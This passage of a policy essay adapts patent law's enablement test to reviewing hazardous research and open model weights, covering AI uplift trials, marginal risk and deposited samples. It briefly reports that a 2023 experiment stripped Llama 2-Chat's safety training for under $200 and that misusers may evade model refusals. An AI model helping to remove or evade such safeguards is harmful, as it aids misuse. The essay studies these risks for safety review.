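But the profiles omit much that the enablement test needs. None of the five thresholds specifies how long the actor has or how many attempts they can make. In 2025, the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised another gap, in an earlier version of OpenAI's novice threshold: it was unclear whether a model would cross it by enabling 0.01% of novices or 100%. Patent lawyers never have to answer that, because their test has only one skilled person, who either succeeds or doesn't. Among real readers, some will succeed where others fail, so reviewers have to decide how many successes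 are too many.

The comparisons in the last column suit the companies' purpose better than a reviewer's. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, helps a company measure how much AI has added in total. But a reviewer has to assume that someone who reads a hazardous paper in December 2026 has the tools available at that time.

### What changes when the reader is a misuser

Patent law can assume that the skilled person wants to make the invention work, because enablement depends only on whether they could. Most people who could misuse a paper never would, so the risk of publishing it depends on those with both the wish and the ability, whose skills may be very different from the average reader's. Ten thousand readers may include no misuser, or one who is far more skilled than the rest.

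The rule that the skilled person can't be inventive therefore serves no purpose in reviewing hazardous research. It makes sense for courts to ignore exceptional readers, because a patent that only they can follow gives the public too little in exchange for the monopoly, but reviewers have no such reason. A draft with a gap that takes real ingenuity to fill doesn't enable the skilled person, but it may still enable the expert in OpenAI's third tier.

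The need for secrecy mostly leaves a misuser less capable than the skilled person, who can ring a supplier, hire a consultant or write to the paper's authors. The US manual requires an application to describe special apparatus only when it is not readily available, on the assumption that the reader can get everything else. For a misuser, "readily available" has to mean available without attracting attention, which may rule out things that any university laboratory can order. The need for secrecy protects the public much more against physical hazards than against digital ones. The deanonymization attack of 2026 needed no special infrastructure, so someone could have carried it out in secret with little trouble.

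A lone misuser also lacks the team of specialists that patent law assumes when an invention spans several fields. A paper that combines, say, speech synthesis with the workings of a bank's security checks could pass the patent test because it enables a team with one expert in each subject, even if neither expert could use it alone. Reviewers who applied the team rule unchanged would overestimate how much such a paper helps an individual.

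How much failure a misuser can tolerate depends on the crime. Suppose a method works in one attempt out of twenty. A fraudster who can try it on fifty people has about a 92% chance of at least one success, and may not mind the forty-odd failures. Someone whose first failure would bring the police has to succeed on the first attempt, and the chance of that is 5%. A chemist trying to make a product might find the same method too unreliable to use. So neither misuser is much like the skilled person, and the two differ even more from each other.

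The misuser may be a stronger or weaker reader than the skilled person, depending on the case. They may be more inventive and patient, but also alone, short of supplies and unfamiliar with most of the literature. Of these weaknesses, AI has probably reduced the last one most. A reader with an AI system that can search and summarise the public literature comes quite close to patent law's fictional skilled person, who has access to all of it.

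### Agents that try to reproduce papers

*PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, is the nearest thing to an experimental enablement test for AI research. AI agents had to reproduce the main results of 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference, writing their own code without looking at the authors' code. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes, which contained 8,316 items in total, and a language model did the marking.

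The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. Researchers who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs attempted a few of the same papers. On three of those papers, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

These scores don't prove that the papers failed to enable. An agent that scored 21% earned about a fifth of the available marks, which is different from reproducing a fifth of the papers. The human result is a better guide to how the scores relate to patent law, because those researchers were about as close to real skilled persons as one could find. They also missed most of the marks, but a paper can easily be enabling in the patent sense even if a competent reader can't reproduce it in 48 hours. That is very little time by the standards of *Wands*, where a single experiment ran from immunising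 a mouse to the final screening.

The PaperBench scores are also out of date. Several generations of models have replaced the ones it tested, and newer agents can do far more without help. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". Where a model can do that, the user's own skill hardly matters, but a misuser still has to get access to the model and get it to comply.

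AI agents are especially good at filling the gaps that count as routine under patent law. If a paper leaves out the hyperparameters, an agent can try hundreds of settings overnight and learn from each failed run. The amount of experimentation may be the same as before, but the human reader no longer has to do it or know how. For software, then, the misuser's lack of patience and training protects the public less than it used to.

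An agent's confidence is not a reliable sign of success, though. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which Victoria Fang, Lisa Larrimore Ouellette and Nicholas Ouellette asked two patent-drafting tools and ChatGPT-4o to write specifications for four fluid dynamics technologies. The tools made some errors on the two technologies that already existed, but generally gave enough detail for a skilled researcher to replicate them. None of the tools produced a workable solution for the two hypothetical technologies, but they still wrote convincing specifications.

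Those tools are old now, and the failure matters less when an agent can test its code by running it than when the only test is to build something physical. A novice who can't tell a sound instruction from a plausible but wrong one may then spend weeks following the wrong one.

### Trials with novices

Two studies from 2026 suggest how large the difference between work on a screen and work at a bench may be. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to work with viruses between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core series, against 6.6% in the internet group, or roughly four people against five.

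The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the results gave an estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives no clear evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 helped novices in the lab, but it doesn't rule out a substantial benefit, especially from later models.

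*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked only on a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. These tasks tested whether people could produce correct answers, which is much easier than making something work.

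Studies of novices using AI are hard to compare because researchers define novices, baseline tools and success in different ways. Their results fit what one would expect from how agents work, which is that a novice with AI can do much more with a paper whose hazard is software than with one whose hazard has to be made in a laboratory. A single profile of "the novice with AI" would therefore be wrong for at least one of these two kinds of paper.

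The laboratory trial also shows why the complaint about 0.01% and 100% of novices matters. If reviewers decided that a source enables novices when one in twenty succeeds, the ordinary internet already did so, but if they required half to succeed, neither the internet nor the AI models did. The participants also had a laboratory and no need for secrecy, so a real misuser with the same training would probably have done worse.

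### Does the skilled person use AI?

Patent lawyers are arguing about a similar problem, which is whether to assume that the skilled person has AI tools. The standard definitions do not mention AI, but they give the skilled person the normal means of doing routine work in the field. On that wording, an AI tool should count once practitioners ordinarily use it. According to Venable's *AI and Enablement After Amgen v. Sanofi* (2025), courts had not directly addressed the question by October 2025.

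Amgen's case shows how much enablement could depend on the tools a skilled person has. The Supreme Court quoted Amgen's own expert as saying that nobody could yet work out an antibody's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. IPWatchdog's *Is AI the Answer for Meeting Patent Enablement Requirements?* points out that less than a year later, Google's AlphaFold 3 could predict these structures and how they fit their targets. The article cites Brendan Bargmann and Robert Bohrer, who argue that such tools remove the undue experimentation that had defeated broad antibody claims. If they are right, a specification as thin as Amgen's might enable a much larger class of antibodies today.

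Venable, a law firm, thinks AI could also count against patent owners. If an inventor relied on a private AI model and left it out of the specification, a challenger can argue that only people with a similar model could reproduce the work. This fits the older rule about apparatus that is not readily available. It also suggests that a reviewer should assume the misuser has help only from AI tools that he could get to cooperate, not from every tool that exists. The skilled person's software never refuses a request, but commercial models often do, so a misuser may have to get around the refusals or use an openly released model with its safeguards removed.

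The more interesting objection came from TFCFM, a commenter on the IPWatchdog article, who argued that if an idea plus an AI tool is enough to enable an invention, it is also enough to make the invention obvious, so nobody can patent it. Another commenter replied that an AI system is not an earlier document and that lawyers cannot simply combine it with one to prove obviousness. That may be right about US procedure, but the worry is reasonable in Europe, where the EPO uses the same level of skill to judge enablement and obviousness. Bucher's *Antibody Claims* explains that because the EPO treats finding new antibodies as routine, it accepts very short disclosures but also treats new antibodies as obvious unless there is something more to them.

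Both halves of this argument apply to hazardous papers. As agents improve, they can reproduce work from less detailed descriptions. If an agent can turn two pages of prose into working software, reviewers should treat the prose almost as they would the code. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (Brundage et al., 2018) distinguished levels of openness by the skill a reader needs to reproduce a capability, and an agent that supplies that skill reduces the differences between them.

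A misuser whose AI agent can fill in almost everything a paper leaves out might not need the paper, because they could have asked the agent directly. Better agents therefore make more papers enabling, even though some of those papers add less to the danger. The troublesome case is a paper that gives little detail but contains an idea the agent would not have tried without it. The enablement test will correctly classify that paper as enabling, but it doesn't measure how much of the danger came from the paper.

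### Replacing one reader with several

Premise 3 holds if amended. Reviewers can replace the skilled person, but only with a stated set of actors, each described by their training, money, time, helpers and AI tools. For a paper on voice imitation, the set might include a fraudster with no programming experience who has a few hundred dollars and a public AI agent, and a criminal group that can pay a competent engineer for six months. A paper that fails to enable the fraudster may still enable the group. Reviewers would therefore consider each actor separately, and treat the paper as enabling if it enables any actor they have reason to fear for that hazard.

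Anyone adapting the test would also need to say how reliably the likely misuser must succeed. A sensible threshold depends on how many such people there are and how much harm one success would do. If one success could kill thousands of people, a success rate of one novice in a hundred may be too high. For petty fraud, the acceptable rate could be much higher. Patent law doesn't help set this threshold, and the safety frameworks don't specify one.

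The set will go out of date quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The May version revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to better fit the threat the company had in mind (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 Anthropic had added a threshold about helping moderately resourced state programmes, whereas the 2026 policy describes a well-resourced team. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its older Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google promises to review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

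An annual update is probably enough for reviewers' assumptions about how much money a criminal group has or what a science graduate knows, but they should update the list of AI tools whenever a markedly better model becomes available to the public. This makes decisions somewhat less consistent, since reviewers could clear a paper in March and restrict a nearly identical one in September. Patent law avoids much of this inconsistency by judging a specification as of its filing date. Reviewers can't do the same, because the misuser may read a paper years after the researcher posted it and use whatever AI agent is available by then.

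## Enabling a reader and adding to what the reader could already do

Once reviewers have described the likely misusers, they can ask whether a paper would enable any of them. This differs slightly from asking whether the paper would help them. A misuser who could already produce the result gains nothing from a paper that explains it perfectly. A less capable misuser may gain a great deal from the paper and still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

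Some notation makes the difference exact. Let P(a, K) be the chance that actor a causes a given harm within a stated period, where K is everything the actor already knows or can find, including AI tools. Let p be the publication. Then:

- p enables a if P(a, K + p) reaches some set level t
- the uplift that p gives a is P(a, K + p) − P(a, K)

In the enablement test, existing knowledge matters only as something the reader adds to the text. A court that finds a specification enabling does not then consider how much the reader could have done without it.

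### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a paper describes part of a hazardous method, and reviewers set t at 50%. Three kinds of actor might try to use it.

| Actor | Chance without the paper | Chance with the paper | Does the paper enable the actor? | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 3% | No | 2 points |
| Competent team | 20% | 45% | No | 25 points |
| State laboratory | 95% | 95% | Yes | 0 points |

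The paper enables the state laboratory but gives it no uplift. The team gets a large uplift but still falls short of t, the level a reader must reach with the paper to count as enabled. No value of t would include the team and exclude the laboratory, because the laboratory does better with the paper than the team does.

The team is also a counterexample to premise 1 if the premise is read strictly, to mean that a publication aids misuse only if it enables somebody. This paper more than doubles the team's chance of success but does not enable the team. A rule that allowed every non-enabling paper to be published would therefore allow this one, if the team were the only reader considered.

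The number of actors also matters. If 1,000 novices, ten teams and one state laboratory tried, the paper would add about 20 successes among the novices, 2.5 among the teams and none at the laboratory. Most of the extra harm would come from the novices, even though the paper does not enable them and hardly helps each one. Relatedly, Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers, who may be the hardest to influence.

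The length of the stated period can also change the answer. A state laboratory with five years to work may succeed with or without the paper, but if it has only one year, its chance of success might be 30% without the paper and 90% with it. Saving a capable misuser time therefore counts as uplift only if the period is short enough.

Uplift is closer than enablement to what reviewers care about, but it is much harder to measure. A trial of one paper, designed like the earlier trials of AI models, would need roughly 800 novices in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in their success rate from 1% to 3%. Enablement is easier to judge because a few competent people can read the paper and say what is missing. This is a reason to keep the patent test as part of a review, even though it measures something slightly different.

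### What attackers would have had anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe split a publication's value to attackers into two factors. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning whether the attackers would have acquired the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from each other. The second is their capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge, which depends on whether they would read and understand the publication, how much of what they need it contains, and whether they could turn knowledge meant for defence into an attack.

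Counterfactual possession corresponds roughly to P(a, K), and the capacity to absorb and apply determines how far P(a, K + p) rises above it. Enablement is mostly about what Shevlane and Dafoe call sufficiency, how much of the necessary knowledge the publication contains. Enablement does not cover the conversion of defensive knowledge very well. Their example is Grover, an AI model that writes fake news articles. When its developers used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Nobody could learn how to write fake news from a published detector, but someone who already has a model could use the detector to help get articles past it.

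A publication most helps actors who can use a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". In the invented example, the team is inside it, the novice is mostly below it and the state laboratory is above it. The zone extends upwards when only a few of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, because almost every capable attacker then needs the paper. It extends downwards when the publication is something like ready-made attack code, which takes little skill to run. AI agents probably lower both ends, because they help weaker actors apply a result and stronger ones discover it themselves.

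The risk of publishing a result depends a good deal on the mix of people who might misuse it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argued that if the only misusers are a few sophisticated ones, researchers can share an easily discovered result fairly widely, because those misusers probably have it or soon will. If there are many unsophisticated misusers, publicising the same result can be risky, because many of them would never have discovered it on their own.

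### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. This is a good defence on a literal reading of the formula, because if the result will be public next month anyway, the paper adds only a month's uplift.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this consideration out. They suggest asking instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose five groups have the same hazardous result and each publishes because it expects the others to. Each group's paper made no difference on its own, but the result would have stayed private if none of them had published.

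A version of this problem arises in tort law. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. No single mine could have prevented the disease by taking precautions, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable. By the same reasoning, K should exclude papers that other researchers are still deciding whether to publish.

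Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. This is harder to accept, because nobody can withdraw that literature, and a reviewer who ignored it would attribute to each new paper dangers that already existed. Their position makes more sense as a precaution against many small additions that each look harmless, but there are ways to guard against those without ignoring earlier papers.

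### Defenders read the paper too

A publication can also reduce misuse. If defenders read it and fix the flaw it describes, P(a, K + p) may fall below P(a, K), which makes the uplift negative. Shevlane and Dafoe think this often happens with software flaws. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw without the publication.

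They doubt that AI research is generally like this, because many misuses of AI exploit social habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The attack worked because people treat a familiar voice as evidence of identity, and a software update can't change that habit. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse "in a significant fraction of cases". This compares only how much publication helps attackers and defenders, and leaves out the wider benefits of science.

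The patent test doesn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so a specification that enables a thousand defenders and one attacker counts as enabling. Reviewers would have to estimate P(a, K + p) after defenders have had time to respond, and for more than one period. Attackers may be ahead in the first week after publication, but a year later the paper may have made everyone safer.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

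People deciding whether to release model weights have argued about the same subtraction, which they call marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined it as the extra risk of intentional misuse that openly released models bring, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An assessor should:

1. identify the threat and who would carry it out
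2. describe the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. look for evidence of added risk
5. consider how easily people could defend against it
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own preliminary assessments, they thought open models added considerable risk for sexual images made without a person's consent, because people could adapt the models to depict a particular victim. They thought the added risk was low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models.

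The second assessment now looks dated. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI used an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, to find and exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Lambert had argued that releasing a model of this strength would speed up existing cyber risks without changing their nature, and still largely thinks so, but is now nervous about it. Either way, an assessment of uplift can become obsolete in two years because the models and the alternatives to them change.

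How much something adds to what a reader could already do also depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They found that by October 2025 at least six companies' safety policies referred to competitors' models in some way. A company that uses a competitor's model as its baseline could reason that weakening its own safeguards would do little harm because the competitor's equally capable model was already less protected.

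For misuse, that reasoning holds only if misusers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Similarly, a second paper on a known hazard adds nothing only if misusers know about the first, can follow it just as easily, and would learn nothing more from reading both. A clearer explanation of an old result can therefore add to what misusers are able to do.

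*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if the baseline moves with the technology, each new model may look safe compared with the most dangerous one already available, even as the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can get a large increase in risk past a rule based on such a baseline by dividing it into smaller steps.

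Recent statements from developers accept part of this criticism. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) justified the release of the company's Inkling models mainly on the ground that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. But the company called a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling made harmful capabilities easier to use. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also held that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible. They warned, however, that small increases can compound over successive releases, and recommended that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

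The Chinese developer DeepSeek went further and built the comparison into its release rules. It published the policy on December 3, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The news site Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to each area of risk. A model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model can be released after routine assessment. One that matches or beats the strongest open model needs further analysis, and one that reaches the overall frontier needs a documented safety margin as well. By December 4 the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, so it is unclear whether the company still intends to follow it.

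### Novelty and obviousness as a baseline

DeepSeek's lowest tier resembles a patent examiner's treatment of an invention that the public already has. To earn a patent, an application must enable the reader, and the invention must also be new and non-obvious.

An invention is not novel if a single earlier disclosure anticipates it. Under section 103 of title 35 of the US Code, an inventor also cannot patent something whose differences from the prior art would have been obvious to a skilled person, and examiners may combine several documents to show this. The invention in *KSR* joined an adjustable car pedal to an electronic sensor. Both already existed, and the Supreme Court held that a skilled designer would have seen the benefit of joining them. European examiners similarly ask whether the skilled person *would* have arrived at the invention, since it is too easy to say afterwards that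 they could have.

Patent law also compares an invention with what was already known, but it does so through the novelty and non-obviousness requirements, which are separate from enablement. A publication rule that borrowed all three requirements would restrict a paper only if it enabled something that was neither known nor obvious. This would supply one of the premises missing from the original argument, that the paper adds meaningfully to what misusers could already do.

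Reviewers could treat a result as known or obvious to an actor if P(a, K) is at least some threshold s. The fuller test then catches a paper only if P(a, K) is below s and P(a, K + p) is at least t, so the uplift exceeds t − s. With s at 10% and t at 50%, every paper the test catches gives some actor more than 40 points of uplift.

Adding novelty and obviousness removes cases of enablement without uplift, such as the state laboratory in the invented example, which could already do the work. The test still misses cases of uplift without enablement, such as the team, whose chance rises from 20% to 45%. To cover the team, reviewers have to lower t to 45% or less and raise s above 20%. If they set the two levels too close together, they will start restricting papers that barely raise anyone's chance. With both at 50%, the test would restrict a paper that raises somebody's chance from 49% to 51%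 but not one that raises it from 1% to 49%.

Reviewers would also have to change what counts as known. In patent law, a thesis can count as prior art if a library has catalogued it, even if hardly anyone has read it. A misuser may never find that thesis. A review article that gathers a dozen such sources might contain nothing new in the patent sense and still help a misuser substantially, though it would help less if the misuser had good AI search tools.

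Obviousness also depends on the reader. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. This raised fears that someone could make smallpox resistant to vaccines in a similar way. As Lewis and colleagues recount, another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable. Even if specialists could have predicted it, a less expert misuser might not have.

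Hindsight is a further difficulty, since a result often looks obvious to someone who has just read it. Patent courts try to correct for this with evidence from before the invention, such as others' failed attempts at the same problem. Reviewers can look for similar evidence, but they will find less of it because few honest researchers set out to produce hazardous results. For the same reason, the lack of an earlier publication is weak evidence that such a result was hard to find.

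### Results assembled from several papers

Suppose a hazardous method has three missing steps, all equally difficult, and three papers each supply a different one. A team has a 2% chance of success with none of the papers, 3% with any one, 5% with any two and 60% with all three. No paper enables the team by itself, so reviewers following anticipation's single-document rule would clear all three. Reviewers need to follow the practice for obviousness instead and include everything already public in K.

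With that change, the first two papers pass and the third does not, because it raises the team's chance from 5% to 60%. This outcome is sensible, but it depends on the order of publication, and the third author may feel unfairly treated. The order matters less if the steps differ in difficulty. Lewis and colleagues compare such information to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. If the team could easily work out the third step, its chance would already have jumped after the second paper, and that paper would have been restricted instead.

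Looking ahead would also help. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend asking what the whole field should do, and that question applies to all three papers together. If reviewers can see early which step is hardest, they can restrict the paper that describes it and allow the other two to be published.

Gradual accumulation is a worse problem for the fuller test. Ten papers might each raise the team's chance by five points, taking it from 5% to 55%, with s at 10% and t at 50% as before. The first paper takes the team to 10%, which is below t and so not enabling. After that, the team's chance is never below s, so each later result counts as known or obvious. The fuller test clears all ten papers. Plain enablement would at least have stopped the ninth, which takes the team from 45% to 50%.

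The baseline that prevents pointless restrictions therefore also lets a series of small additions through. To fix this, reviewers could measure P(a, K) as of a fixed earlier date, and P(a, K + p) with everything now available. The ninth paper would then fail the fuller test, because the team started at 5%. Reviewers would have to move the date forward eventually, or they would restrict papers on things that everyone has been able to do for years. Moving it every few years, after looking at the total increase, would be much safer than resetting it with each paper.

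Some evidence suggests that potentially hazardous pieces are common in the open literature. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected 52,713 biology preprints from 2024 and 2025 and used keywords to select 2,361 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent against 17 criteria, such as whether the work might extend the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect. The model scored each preprint three times, and the 232 that averaged at least three out of five on any criterion were flagged. At the same rate, about 550 of the 2,361 would be flagged, or 1% of the whole collection.

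The scores distinguished between subjects. A random sample of 500 preprints that the keywords had not selected averaged 0.02 out of five. But GPT-4.1's average score for the selected preprints was about six times that of a second AI model, so the number of flags depends heavily on which model does the scoring. Sharma and colleagues also had little human validation, and they caution that a flag does not mean a paper is dangerous.

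The study is even weaker evidence about enablement. Abstracts leave out most of the detail that a reader would need to carry out the work. GPT-4.1's repeated scores were also least consistent for routes to making or acquiring dangerous agents and for details relevant to weapons, which are among the criteria closest to enablement. Because the model scored each preprint separately, the results do not show whether several preprints together would enable a reader when none would alone. Somebody would have to try combining them to find out, and a successful attempt would produce the instructions that the reviewers were worried about.

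## Model weights and code as things instead of descriptions

A patent specification tells its reader how to make something. A weights file is the finished thing.

Suppose a company trains a model that is good at breaking into computer systems, and posts the weights with one page of instructions for loading them. The page does not mention the training, so no other laboratory could use it to build a similar model. A reviewer who asked only whether readers could reproduce the company's work would clear the release, even though readers could use the model without reproducing that work. Epoch AI, for example, used GLM-5.3 to exploit a flaw in Firefox without having to train the model first.

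The wording of premise 1 hides this problem because "the hazardous result" can mean either the model or a successful break-in. People who download the weights never reproduce the model, but they might reproduce the break-in the same afternoon. With a paper that describes a method, a reader usually has to reproduce both, since they must build the tool before using it.

### Running, adapting and recreating a model

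Someone who wants a model's abilities can run a copy, adapt a copy through further training, or recreate the model from scratch. These options take very different amounts of skill and money.

Running a model mostly takes memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end graphics processor. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes and needs a server with several of them. One person can rent either by the hour. The software for loading the files is free, and an AI agent can help a beginner install it.

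Adapting a model takes somewhat more skill, because it requires collecting suitable examples and noticing when the training has gone wrong. It can still be very cheap. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one processor and less than $200 to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, including the version with 70 billion weights. The same job probably costs less now. Removing refusals is an easy case, though, because the weights already contain the relevant knowledge. Adding expertise the model lacks usually takes much more data and compute.

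Recreating a model takes a skilled team, a great deal of data and far more compute than running it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its 2024 model V3 at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Having the finished weights is of limited help in recreating a model, because they contain no record of the data or settings that produced them. People can train a new model to imitate an old one's answers, but the imitation may be worse.

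| What the developer releases | Can others run the model? | Can they adapt it? | Can they recreate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed paper | Only after recreating it | Only after recreating it | Yes, with enough skill, data and compute |
| The training code | Only after recreating it | Only after recreating it | More easily than from the paper |
| The weights, with no explanation | Yes | Usually | No |
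| Access through a website | Yes, while the developer allows it | Only if the developer offers it | No |

A reproduction test depends only on the last column, so it would rate the third and fourth rows as the safest kinds of release. However, the developer can close a website but can't recall a file that people have copied.

Source code is partly a description and partly a finished thing, since people can read it to learn a method or just run it. Patent courts have tended to accept a good description in place of the code. In *Fonar v. General Electric* (1997), a case about the duty to disclose the best way of carrying out an invention, the Federal Circuit said that writing the code was normally within a programmer's skill once the inventor had disclosed what the software does. A description can't replace weights in the same way, because no programmer could write down 70 billion suitable numbers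 after reading what the model does. The only ways to get them are to copy the file or train a model.

### Organisms that nobody could describe

Patent applicants faced a similar difficulty with micro-organisms. Alexander Argoudelis and his colleagues had discovered two antibiotics, which they obtained by growing a particular strain of bacterium. They could describe the strain and how to grow it, but a reader without the strain had no reliable way to find or make it. Before applying for a US patent, they deposited a culture with a government collection, which would supply samples to the public once the patent issued.

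The patent office objected that the public could not get the strain on the date of the application. In *In re Argoudelis* (1970), the US Court of Customs and Patent Appeals rejected this objection. The office could get the strain while it considered the application, and everyone else could get it once the patent was granted. That was soon enough, because the patent did not bind the public until then.

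Readers of the patent could therefore make the antibiotics, although they couldn't have made the bacterium. The court accepted a sample of the bacterium in place of instructions for making it.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and related rights, states in its *Summary of the Budapest Treaty* that when an invention involves a micro-organism, disclosure "is not possible in writing" and requires a deposit. A conference of 29 states adopted the treaty in Budapest in April 1977. A country that allows or requires such deposits for patents must recognise one made with any approved international depositary, so applicants don't need to send a culture to every country.

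Weights resemble a deposited culture in that the holder can make as many copies as they want from one sample, and can alter the copies without knowing how the original arose. The main difference is that somebody could write the weights down. A printout of 70 billion numbers, at 5,000 to a page, would run to 14 million pages. It would be complete and exact, but a skilled person would learn almost nothing from reading it, while somebody who scanned it back into a computer would have the model. Reviewers therefore have to distinguish things from descriptions by whether people would learn from the release or just use it, since either can consist of text.

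Deposits also come with controls that published text lacks. Under the European Patent Convention's rules, an applicant can require that only an independent expert receive a sample until the patent is granted. Recipients must promise not to pass the sample on and to use it only for experiments. Patent offices therefore have decades of practice at publishing descriptions to everyone while depositaries decide who gets samples.

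### A product that nobody could copy

Inventors deposit cultures to satisfy the enablement requirement. A company that sells a product but keeps the recipe secret raises a different question, which is whether patent law treats the product as available to the public if nobody else could make it.

The Enlarged Board of Appeal, the highest judicial body under the European Patent Convention, answered this on July 2, 2025, in EPO's *G 0001/23*. The case concerned ENGAGE 8400, a polymer on sale for making solar cells, among other uses. An opponent wanted to rely on it as prior art against a later patent. The patent's owner replied that a skilled person could not have reproduced the polymer, so it wasn't prior art. In a 1992 opinion that seemed to support the owner, the Enlarged Board had stated that a product's composition counted as prior art when skilled people could analyse and reproduce the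 product.

The Board thought that the owner's argument led to an absurd result. To make anything, a skilled person needs starting materials. If a material that nobody can reproduce doesn't legally exist, then each starting material has to be reproducible, and so do its own ingredients. The chain ends at crude oil or the chemical elements, which chemists take from nature and can't make. The prior art would then be "an empty set". No product would qualify, and neither would any written recipe, since nobody could legally be assumed to have the ingredients.

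The Board also rejected a compromise, which was to accept the polymer as prior art but exclude its composition. It reasoned that chemists choose materials for the properties their composition gives them.

The Board concluded that "reproduce" in the 1992 opinion had to include getting the product again from the seller. The test was the ability "to obtain and possess the physical product", which anything on the market passes automatically. The Board distinguished between what people can learn from the physical product and what they would need to know to manufacture it, and held that a product could be prior art even if people lacked the knowledge to manufacture it.

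This is a good model for weights. People who download a model obtain and possess it, whether or not they could train one. The case is even stronger for weights, because a buyer who uses up a sack of polymer has to order more, whereas one download lasts indefinitely. But the Board was deciding what the public already had, and it did not say that an inventor could satisfy the sufficiency requirement by selling a product without explaining anything.

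Reviewers should count public weights among the starting materials available to a reader, as the Board did with polymers. Suppose a paper explains how to adapt a large model for some harmful purpose, and only three companies could train such a model. The paper enables almost nobody while the weights are private, but it may enable anyone who can rent a processor once one company releases its weights. Reviewers should expect each major release to make some earlier papers more dangerous.

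### Changing a product without its recipe

In the EPO case *T 1044/23* (2025), Dow opposed Basell's patent on a type of polyethylene for injection moulding, pointing out that two resins it had been selling met the terms of the claim. The opposition division had disregarded the resins because nobody else knew how to make them. After the Enlarged Board's ruling, the appeal board accepted them as prior art, and the claim as granted failed for lack of novelty.

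Basell had a narrower fallback claim, which required a density of at least 0.955 grams per cubic centimetre. Dow's resins had a density of 0.952. Dow argued that a skilled person could easily reproduce the resins, or make something similar, and raise the density a little. The board accepted that chemists knew how to make polyethylene denser, but found that Dow hadn't shown they could do so while keeping the other properties within the claimed limits. The exact manufacturing process was probably confidential to Dow. Basell kept its patent on the narrower claim.

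Buyers of Dow's resin could use it, analyse it and modify it "within the limits" of their competence, but a fairly small change in density might have required them to know how to make it. Model weights are much easier to alter, because further training starts from the finished numbers and doesn't require the original data or training code. Recreating a model can cost many thousands of times as much as adapting it, as the $200 experiment on Llama 2-Chat showed.

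### Neural networks without their training data

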